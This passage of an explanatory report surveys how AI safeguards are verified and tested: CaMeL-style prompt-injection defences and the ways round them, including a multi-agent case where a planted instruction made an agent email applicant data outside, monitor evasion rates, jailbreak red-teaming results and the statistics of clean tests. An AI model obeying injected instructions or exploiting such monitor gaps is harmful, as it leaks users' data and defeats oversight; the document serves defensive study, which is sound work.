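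Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in the middle part of CompCert, which the proof did cover, and found none. Every other compiler they tested had errors in its middle part. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to more of the front end, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer find cases where the development version produced wrong code.

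Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They spent more than eight months examining three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols that coordinate the servers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. Two of the tool bugs could make the tool accept an incorrect program as verified.

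In one system, a client could hide a second command inside the name of the record it requested, and the server would execute that command. The verified part correctly executed the commands it received, but the connecting code, which the proof did not cover, had already turned part of the name into a command.

These were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are a small sample, but both studies support trusting the proved part of a system more than testing alone would justify, and concentrating tests on the edges of that part. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the edges were usually only a few hundred lines.

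### CaMeL, a reference monitor for agents

AI agents also confuse data with commands. An agent that reads e-mail or web pages may find an instruction there to forward the user's files to a stranger, and obey it as if it came from the user. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. No one has found a reliable way to train a model to follow instructions from one source and ignore those from another.

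Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, therefore left the model unreliable and put a reference monitor around it. Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models and an *interpreter*, which is ordinary software. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

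1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest e-mail, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and records that the text comes from an untrusted source.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the e-mail and returns an address. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the e-mail cannot make it send or delete anything.
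4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the e-mail.
5. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker wrote the e-mail and gave their own address as Bob's. The attacker cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the e-mail. But the quarantined model will return the false address. Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but no tags, would have sent the message there. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from an untrusted text, so the policy stops the message.

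*Information-flow control* tracks where data came from and keeps it out of places where it could do damage. The final check uses no language model, only a tag and a list of addresses. The policy is therefore decidable, and every action passes through the interpreter before it happens, so an exact monitor is possible here by Amer and colleagues' theorem on monitors.

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, has 97 tasks for agents and 629 security test cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL also nearly tripled the amount of text the models had to read and write.

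Some requests don't fit the design. For example, if a user tells an agent to do whatever the latest e-mail asks for, the privileged model cannot plan the steps without reading the e-mail.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who must approve many actions may start to approve everything. Even without getting tired, a reviewer who misses one bad request in ten will let at least one through in 93% of campaigns of 25 requests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated agents that an attacker fully controlled, with a human reviewer as the only protection. Under most settings the attacker always obtained a severe action, and when the reviewer never tired, the attacker did so in 93% of cases. These results depend on assumed error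 rates, but the paper proposes a sensible remedy, which is to have software automatically refuse all further requests after a fixed number.

### Ways around CaMeL

A program can reveal data without copying it. Suppose a program sets a note to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a confidential file mentions a lawsuit. If the file doesn't mention one, the line that would have tagged the note never runs, so the note stays untagged. Yet anyone who knows the program and reads "no" can tell that the file doesn't mention a lawsuit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) gives examples of this kind against CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags such dependencies.

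*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked definitions to compare designs. In an example with two models but no tags, an injected instruction makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends. With CaMeL-style tags and a monitor, the same plan is secure whatever the quarantined model returns. Each result applies to a single plan, and the paper does not model the strict mode.

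A larger gap appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both ignored this instruction. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user and emailed the data to the outside address. As in the verified servers, data was treated as a command at a boundary that the guarantee did not cover.

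On a benchmark for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent. The 0.2% figure offers only limited reassurance, because Peters-Gill and colleagues had already shown that a working attack existed, and an attacker who knows of it can use it rather than choosing prompts at random. Their repair passes untrusted data between agents through a separate channel and keeps the data's tags. With the repair, no attack on the benchmark succeeded, but the agents completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the most capable models. The experiments used CaMeL without policies on individual tool calls, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans.

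CaMeL also needs actions that a program can inspect. An instruction to send a message has a recipient, a subject and a body, and a policy can refer to each. Many agents instead type free-form commands or click on a screen. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style check on agents that type commands, and the check left the success rate of attacks about the same. The study also tested an adaptation of Progent, which limits an agent to the permissions its task needs. This adaptation cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results apply to the adaptations, not to the original systems. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the two-model design to agents that operate a computer, but without the policies on data, so an attacker may still be able to feed such an agent false data even if they cannot add steps to its plan.

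The quality of the monitor matters a lot. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 ways of disguising a forbidden action. A monitor that checked only which tools the agent used would have let 27 through, and one with simple checks on the details would have let 18 through. Careful checks reduced this to six, and permissions tied to the user's task reduced it to one. They also tested the last monitor on two small open models, which attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks. The monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%.

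Most of these figures come from fixed collections of attacks, chosen without the defence in mind. Narisetty and colleagues point out that other defences looked just as strong until attackers adapted to them. They wrote an attack specifically against Progent and tested it on a small open model. Progent had reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one kind of adapted attack on one weak model.

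*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CaMeL, checks the privileged model's program before the agent acts. It converts the program into a diagram of every order in which its steps could run, and a tool called a model checker then looks for any path that breaks a rule. A rule might require that a security agent never disconnect a computer from the network without approval, or that it eventually close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL alone cannot easily enforce the ticket rule, because it checks each action as it happens and no single action breaks that rule.

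If a plan fails the check, the tool returns the path that breaks the rule, and the model can repair its plan before acting. The diagram includes some paths that could never occur, so the tool may reject safe plans. A language model can also translate rules from ordinary English into logic. If it mistranslates one, the model checker will correctly check plans against the wrong rule.

### Contextual Integrity Verification

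Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, tries to enforce information-flow control inside the model. Gupta's method, Contextual Integrity Verification, attaches a signed label to every token, with five levels of trust from the developer's instructions down to text from the web. It then changes the model's *attention*, the mechanism by which the model draws on other tokens when processing each one. This is meant to stop less trusted tokens from influencing more trusted ones.

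In tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, none of 346 attack prompts succeeded with the defence in place, compared with about half without it. The defence raised the average response time from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. Gupta also presents a theorem that a more trusted token is mathematically independent of every less trusted one.

The theorem does not follow from the rule printed in the paper. The theorem requires that a trusted token never draw on a less trusted one, but the rule stops a token from drawing on *more* trusted ones, so the developer's instructions can draw on web text. This may be a slip in the formula, and reversing it would repair the proof. But the repaired theorem would still not protect the model's answer from a web page. Every generated token receives the lowest trust level of any token before it, so after the model has read the page, its answer counts as web text, and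 the theorem protects only more trusted tokens. The remaining evidence is a good test result against a fixed set of prompts.

### Permitted actions with harmful content

Even a monitor that works perfectly lets an agent write a false report in a file it is allowed to edit, or put a fraudulent link in an e-mail it is allowed to send. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, an attacker who fully controlled the model achieved something of this kind in 23% of episodes, but never an action that they rated as severe. Checking the details of an action more carefully doesn't help, because every detail that the policy covers already complies with it.

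Narisetty and colleagues treat a harmful action by an agent as a failure of authorisation, and harmful output from a chatbot as a failure of content. Proofs about the surrounding software address authorisation. They can establish where data went and which actions occurred, but not whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous.

In the merger example, suppose an AI agent drafts the employee's letters and can read the merger file. If the interpreter tags everything the agent derives from that file, it can stop the hint about the Leeds lunch, or even a message in secret code, as easily as a plain announcement, because the check ignores the wording. But if the employee types the hint from memory, the hint has no tag, so the check can't catch it.

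A model's own knowledge has no useful tags either. Training mixes what the model learned from millions of documents into the same weights, so no interpreter can trace one sentence of an answer to a virology paper and the next to a cookbook. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, but in a jailbreak of a hosted model such as Claude Fable 5, the user is the attacker. The only action is returning text to the person who asked for it, so CaMeL has nothing to block.

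### Evidence that a guardrail ran

For dangerous advice, then, the software around the model can at best guarantee that a classifier examines every answer. A user or regulator who can't see the developer's servers may want evidence that this happened. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to produce that evidence using a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot easily alter.

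The developer loads a public guardrail program into this area, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program. The developer's private agent then runs under the program's control. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and a code derived from the request and the answer. A user can compute the expected fingerprint from the public program and compare it with the signed one. If the developer changes a line of the guardrail or edits the answer afterwards, the values will not match. Jin and colleagues simulated such tampering 210 times, and the check detected it every time.

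Running the agent this way made responses about a third slower. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. Users also have to trust the company that makes or operates the protected hardware, in this case Amazon.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such evidence as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and the hardware would still sign a valid statement for each example the guardrail missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail to find inputs that get past it, and a flaw in the guardrail program might let the private agent avoid it. The signed statement is therefore good evidence that the guardrail always ran, but it provides no evidence that all of the guardrail's judgments were correct.

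The requirement for a public guardrail is a problem for companies that keep their classifiers secret from attackers. An independent examiner could perhaps inspect a secret classifier and publish only its fingerprint. Users could then confirm that the version screening their requests was the one the examiner had inspected, which an ordinary certificate cannot show for a hosted service.

### Guaranteed safe AI

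Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system will not cause harm in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes an approach with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it fails. For instance, the limit might be that a certain accident has less than a one in a million chance of happening in a year.

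*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI systems write both the programs and the proofs. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a small and simple program can check it. People would need to trust the checker, not the AI that found the proof.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, so they apply to the world only as far as the world model is accurate. For the most serious dangers, he argues, nobody has an accurate enough model or could measure the starting conditions it would need. For example, engineers could prove that a machine that makes DNA checks every order against a list of forbidden sequences, much as the word filter checks e-mails against a list of terms. But to prove that no order it accepts could ever harm anyone, they would have to predict what any sequence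 might do in a living body.

Supporters of the programme can reply that a world model need not be complete. It can allow for many possibilities, with the guarantee holding in all of them, and engineers can start with narrow tasks. This is a good reply for systems like the aircraft networks, whose surroundings can be described mostly by distances, speeds and courses. It is much weaker for a model that answers questions from the public, because the world model would have to include what each reader might do with an answer.

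The agent defences that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 include policies and programs that enforce them, but no model of the world beyond the agent's tools. They therefore implement part of what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, and Dickson's objection does not apply to them because the researchers claim less.

AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs, and they can increasingly do the kind of work that took up much of the 20 person-years seL4 required. This could make it practical for developers to verify the interpreter around an agent, the channels between agents and the code that sends each answer to a classifier, and to repeat the proofs after every update. If proofs take less work, developers can also prove some things they would otherwise have to assume. CompCert's developer dealt with front-end bugs by verifying more of the front end, and seL4's developers expect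 that proofs could eventually cover its assembly and boot code.

Dickson's objection still holds, because it doesn't depend on how much work proofs take. CompCert's proof was valid, but it relied on an incomplete description of the processor. A proof checker could not have detected that, since it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the description. Someone found the error by running the compiler and passing its output to another program. An AI system could write both the proof and the world model for the DNA machine, but people would still have to test that model against real organisms, and they could not test every sequence.

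## What attempts to break safeguards show

A developer that cannot prove its safeguards are free of mistakes can ask people to look for them. This practice is now called red-teaming, and Anderson's panel knew it as the work of tiger teams. How much a failed attempt to break the safeguards proves depends on who tried, for how long and with what tools.

### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with the leading AI companies, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

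The time needed to break safeguards had risen sharply, however. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, whose safeguards against biological misuse it had tried to break. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

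The comparison rests on one timing for each of two systems, in one of the most heavily defended categories. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that it took five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse but ten minutes to break those against other harmful content. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, also said that models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones.

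More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Across the models in a public competition, scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that the amount of work a developer had put into its defences mattered most.

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had recently obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened. If anything, six hours suggests progress outside biology, where ten minutes had sometimes been enough.

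Hours of expert time can also be a misleading measure of how hard a safeguard is to break when software does part of the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an attacker may need less expert time but more computing time.

### A bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-documented tests of a single defence. The defence uses one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers, both trained from written rules in much the same way as Fable 5's biology classifier.

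Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made a prototype give detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run to be a practical product.

The company then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

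The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but 440 of the 10,000 prompts still got through. Someone picking prompts from the collection at random would have needed about 23 tries on average to find one that worked.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

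Anthropic judged the results of its own test, and it benefits from a strict definition of "universal". It had a reason for its distinction, since the borderline jailbreak required the participant to supply parts of one answer. Still, all four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, which is what an attacker with those questions would have wanted.

Two conditions also made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious accounts and fix a weakness once it found one.

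### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The main change was to check each answer together with the question that led to it. This removes one of the assumptions in the proof by Glukhov and colleagues, which concerned guards that check only the output.

The final version also uses a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model has already done. It checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the larger classifier were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, so the second check added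 more protection.

Paid red-teamers tested four systems by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. A universal jailbreak had to get answers that detailed to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by these testers | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
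|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. Anthropic measured the refusal rate by running the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything.

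There is good evidence that the newer system uses much less compute than the older one, but weaker evidence that it is more robust. At the older system's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. They found one, and a gap that size can easily arise by chance. The comparison is also weakened because the four systems protected different models and Anthropic changed the bounty's questions and payments along the way.

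For the third system in the table, the result depended on who did the testing. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Comparable results for OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published less data that outsiders can compare. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external tests, but gives no hours or success rates. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

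That is a big improvement on the same set of tests. OpenAI attributes it to new training methods, so the improvement is mainly in the model's own refusals, and the separate classifiers may stop some of the remaining requests. But an outsider can't work out from a percentage based on a company's own collection of attacks how long a skilled person would need to find an attack that works.

The most useful figures on Google's models come from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), in which FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested several companies' models in the same way. The researchers combined known jailbreak methods into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The researchers counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical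 weapons or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The differences between companies are too large to be due to luck. They also support the institute's view that robustness depends on investment, because Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

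The zeros need more caution because an automatic grader decided whether each answer was harmful. When people checked a sample, they found that the grader had missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. If a grader misses a third of all successes, an attack that works every time will score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The effect would be smaller if the grader mostly missed borderline answers. The checked sample contained no successful jailbreak of an OpenAI or Anthropic model, so it doesn't measure how often the grader would miss one.

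Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to a particular model's responses, though such attacks are often stronger. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says the two clean results are "not a certificate of safety."

### What a clean test proves

Surgeons face a similar problem when they report a series of operations with no deaths. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple rule for such cases. If something has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

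The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose each attempt to break a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the chance is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* is about 3 at the limit, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

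If 1,000 attempts to break a safeguard all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 0.3%, so it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Rates far below that limit still matter to an attacker who can try often. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, a test of 1,000 attempts will find no successes 99% of the time. But someone who makes a million attempts can expect about ten successes, and the chance of getting none is roughly one in 22,000. A million attempts is within reach of an attacker with suitable software, since the volunteers in Anthropic's public challenge sent 300,000 messages in a week. Testers would need 300,000 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit down to one in 100,000, and no finite number would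 bring it to zero.

By the same rule, Anthropic's first two trials do not contradict each other. The first produced no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours, which is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours if successes come at a steady rate. The second, a public challenge, produced one in about 3,700 hours, which is within that limit.

Timm and colleagues used the same reasoning for their $14,200 figure. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, we can be 95% confident that at most about three in 1,000 such attacks are. An attacker trying random attacks would need at least 333 on average to find a universal one, and the researchers multiplied a number like this by the cost of testing each attack. They report the same figure wherever they found no universal jailbreak, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one model.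 If they had tested ten times as many attacks and still found no universal jailbreak, the formula would have given a lower bound ten times as high.

The floor applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true success rate were three in 1,000, an attacker would have a nearly 10% chance of succeeding within the first 33 attacks, at about a tenth of the average cost.

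### Attackers who learn and share

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but people who attack safeguards learn from each failure. A tester's fiftieth prompt is usually a revision of the forty-ninth, so a thousand prompts from one person may test only a few ideas. If none of those ideas can work, every prompt will fail. If the tester is making progress, each attempt is more likely to succeed than the one before, and the early failures provide little evidence about how later attempts will go.

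Anthropic's public challenge fits the second pattern. All four participants who completed it did so in the last two of its seven days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. The obvious explanation is that participants learned as they went, but Anthropic also announced prizes during the week, which may have encouraged people to try harder.

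One remedy is to count people instead of prompts. None of the 183 participants in the first bounty found a universal jailbreak, so by the rule of three, up to 1.6% of similar people might find one with similar effort. This claim is much weaker than one based on hundreds of thousands of prompts, but it is easier to defend.

Even this holds only if future attackers resemble the testers. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-classifier system differed from the bounty participants and had better tools. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that attacks adapted to their targets could get past most of twelve published defences that had looked strong in their designers' tests.

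Attackers can also copy each other's methods, which makes an average success rate unreliable. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the rate may jump from one in a million to nearly one in one, whereas a rare surgical complication doesn't change the next patient's risk. The old average then no longer applies, and the important factors are how soon the developer learns of the jailbreak and how quickly it can respond.

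Defenders also learn, and a developer that closes accounts after repeated suspicious prompts may stop a campaign long before its millionth attempt. This improves security in practice, but it doesn't simplify the statistics, because each attempt now affects whether the next one can happen.

### A statistical certificate for a guardrail

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a formal guarantee. The guardrail is an ordinary language model with written instructions to block or allow each text. The operator chooses the largest acceptable share of missed attacks, such as 10%, and the procedure looks for instructions that meet this limit while letting through as many harmless texts as possible.

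The simpler of their two methods has three steps:

1. Software writes 20 versions of the instructions, using one set of examples.
2. The guardrail runs with each version on a separate set of labelled attacks, and the method calculates an upper limit for each version's true miss rate.
3. Among the versions whose upper limit is acceptable, the method selects the one that blocks the fewest harmless texts. If none qualifies, it issues no certificate.

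With at least 90% probability, the true miss rate of the selected version is within the operator's limit. This guarantee is "finite-sample", which means it holds for the number of examples actually used, not only for an infinite number.

The method has to correct for having tried 20 versions of the guardrail. If a single version catches 22 attacks out of 22, its miss rate is at most 10%, with 90% confidence. But if 20 versions each miss slightly more than 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one catches all 22 is more than 80%. The method therefore divides the permitted 10% chance of error among the versions, which leaves 0.5% for each. To qualify, a version must then catch 51 attacks out of 51, or 528 out of 528 if the limit on the miss rate is 1%. A developer that tests 20 versions and reports only the best result, without such a correction, overstates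 the evidence for that version.

The second method uses test results to write better instructions. Repeatedly revising instructions after the same test also risks fitting them to that test and little else. Jawad and colleagues prevent this by revealing only limited information about the held-back attacks and stopping when a fixed allowance runs out.

In the experiments, every certified guardrail stayed within its limit on new examples. With a limit of 10%, one guardrail missed 1% of the attacks in a public collection of hidden instructions and allowed 78% of harmless texts. With a limit of 30%, the same model missed 18% and allowed 89%. The simpler method found nothing it could certify in four of the 12 settings, while the second method found something to certify in all 12.

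These miss rates are high for a safeguard against weapons or serious hacking. If a guardrail missed one attack in ten and attempts were independent, an attacker would more likely than not get through within seven tries. More importantly, the guarantee applies only if future attacks are random draws from the same mix as the examples. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate the guarantee, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt.

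In one test, an attacker could try up to 100 variations of each attack. A guardrail certified at a 10% miss rate missed no more than 7% of attacks, while two guardrails produced by ordinary optimisation methods missed up to 80%. This result is encouraging, but the certification does not guarantee it. The certified guardrail also blocked 42% of harmless texts in the main experiment.

Such a certificate suits a steady stream of familiar attacks, such as copies of old jailbreaks that many people try once. An operator could check regularly whether the attacks have changed. The certificate gives no assurance against someone who studies the guardrail and writes a new attack.

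### Effort as a measure

Time and money are better measures of how well a safeguard resists an attacker who learns from failures, because they cover the whole campaign, including the failed attempts. The Common Criteria's attack potential rests on the same idea. An evaluator who reports that an expert needed seven hours to bypass a safeguard doesn't have to assume that every prompt had the same chance of working.

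When an expert finds a jailbreak in seven hours, it shows that seven hours can be enough to break the safeguard. Another expert might need two hours, and anyone who has the finished jailbreak needs only minutes. When testers fail for 1,700 hours, the result suggests that similar people usually need a lot of time, but one of them might still succeed soon afterward.

A claim about a safeguard has to specify the attacker's skill. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of those chosen by the red-teamer. Timm and colleagues warn that their cost estimates assume an attacker who already has their software. By another calculation in the same report, the cost for Grok 4.5 is $102 to $206 in each area where they found a jailbreak, instead of $58 overall. The models rank the same either way, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

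Evaluators also define success differently. One may require an answer to every question on a list, another to 75% of them. A bypass may also make the model's answers worse. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two attacks on the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. A poor answer may help an attacker little more than a refusal would. But the UK institute's jailbreaks caused little loss of accuracy, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models improve.

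Finally, any claim about a safeguard needs a date, including an estimate of the effort needed to break it. The institute argues that strong safeguards are still worth having because they delay the point when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Other defences can improve in the meantime. To plan around that delay, officials need to estimate how long it will last and update the estimate as attackers improve.

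The evidence supports a limited claim about how well the classifiers that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted paid testers. By January 2026, the testers had spent about 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. A claim about what an intelligence service with its own automated tools could do would need a different test.

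## Certification schemes written for machine learning

An outside body could certify a limited claim of this kind, as the FIDO Alliance, an association of technology and security companies, already does in biometrics. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face relies on a learned classifier, which a thief may try to deceive with a photograph or a mask. The FIDO Alliance certifies such classifiers after a laboratory has attacked them. A product can pass even if some attacks succeed, as long as their share stays within a published limit.

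### Masks, photographs and gelatin fingers

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers tests of *presentation attack detection*, the ability of a biometric system to detect that someone is showing its sensor a fake. It defines the error rates that a laboratory must report, but not the attack levels or the pass mark. The American laboratory iBeta therefore defined its own levels, as its *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* explains.

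The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sort attacks into three levels, using much the same factors as the Common Criteria's attack potential.

| Level | Time | Expertise | Examples for face recognition | Types the laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | A printed photograph, or one shown on a phone | 6 |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | A paper mask, or a video of the person moving and blinking | 8 |
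| C | More than a week | One or more experts | A silicone or theatrical mask | 0 |

For each type of attack, the laboratory makes one fake for each of 15 volunteers and presents each fake ten times, for 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in all. The laboratory has to tailor four of the eight Level B types to the technology under test, so the product's maker can't prepare only for standard fakes.

For a sensor in a phone or login device, the lower grades of certificate allow 15% of the attempts of each type to fool it, or 22 out of 150. The higher grades allow 7%, or 10 out of 150. A sensor could therefore be fooled in 308 of the 2,100 attempts and still earn a lower-grade certificate. The limits are stricter for services that compare a selfie with an identity document, which may be fooled by at most 7% of the attempts of each type and 4% of all attempts, or 84 of the 2,100.

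The programme also limits how often a product may turn away genuine users, to no more than 5% or 7% of them depending on the grade. At the highest grade for sensors, a product must also accept fewer than one in 10,000 strangers who show their own face or finger. The limit for deliberate fakes is 700 times as high, which gives some idea of how much an attacker's effort raises the error rate. The FIDO Alliance itself warns that the figure for strangers provides no information about a dedicated attack.

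The 7% limit applies to an average over 15 people, which may hide large differences between them. If a gelatin finger fooled a sensor in all ten attempts for one volunteer and in none for the other 14, the total would be 10 out of 150 and the sensor would pass. The limit also applies to the rate the laboratory observed. Even if all attempts were independent, 10 successes in 150 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11%.

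Attackers can also try more than once. The FIDO rules limit a remote identity check to five tries. If a fake works 7% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker would get through within five tries about 30% of the time.

Other laboratories use very different pass marks. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes a Level 2 test with five types of attack, a limit of $300 on materials for each, and a maximum attack success rate of 1%. A buyer told only that a product passed a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't know whether the maximum success rate was 1% or 15%, or how much the testers could spend.

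### Attacks that skip the camera

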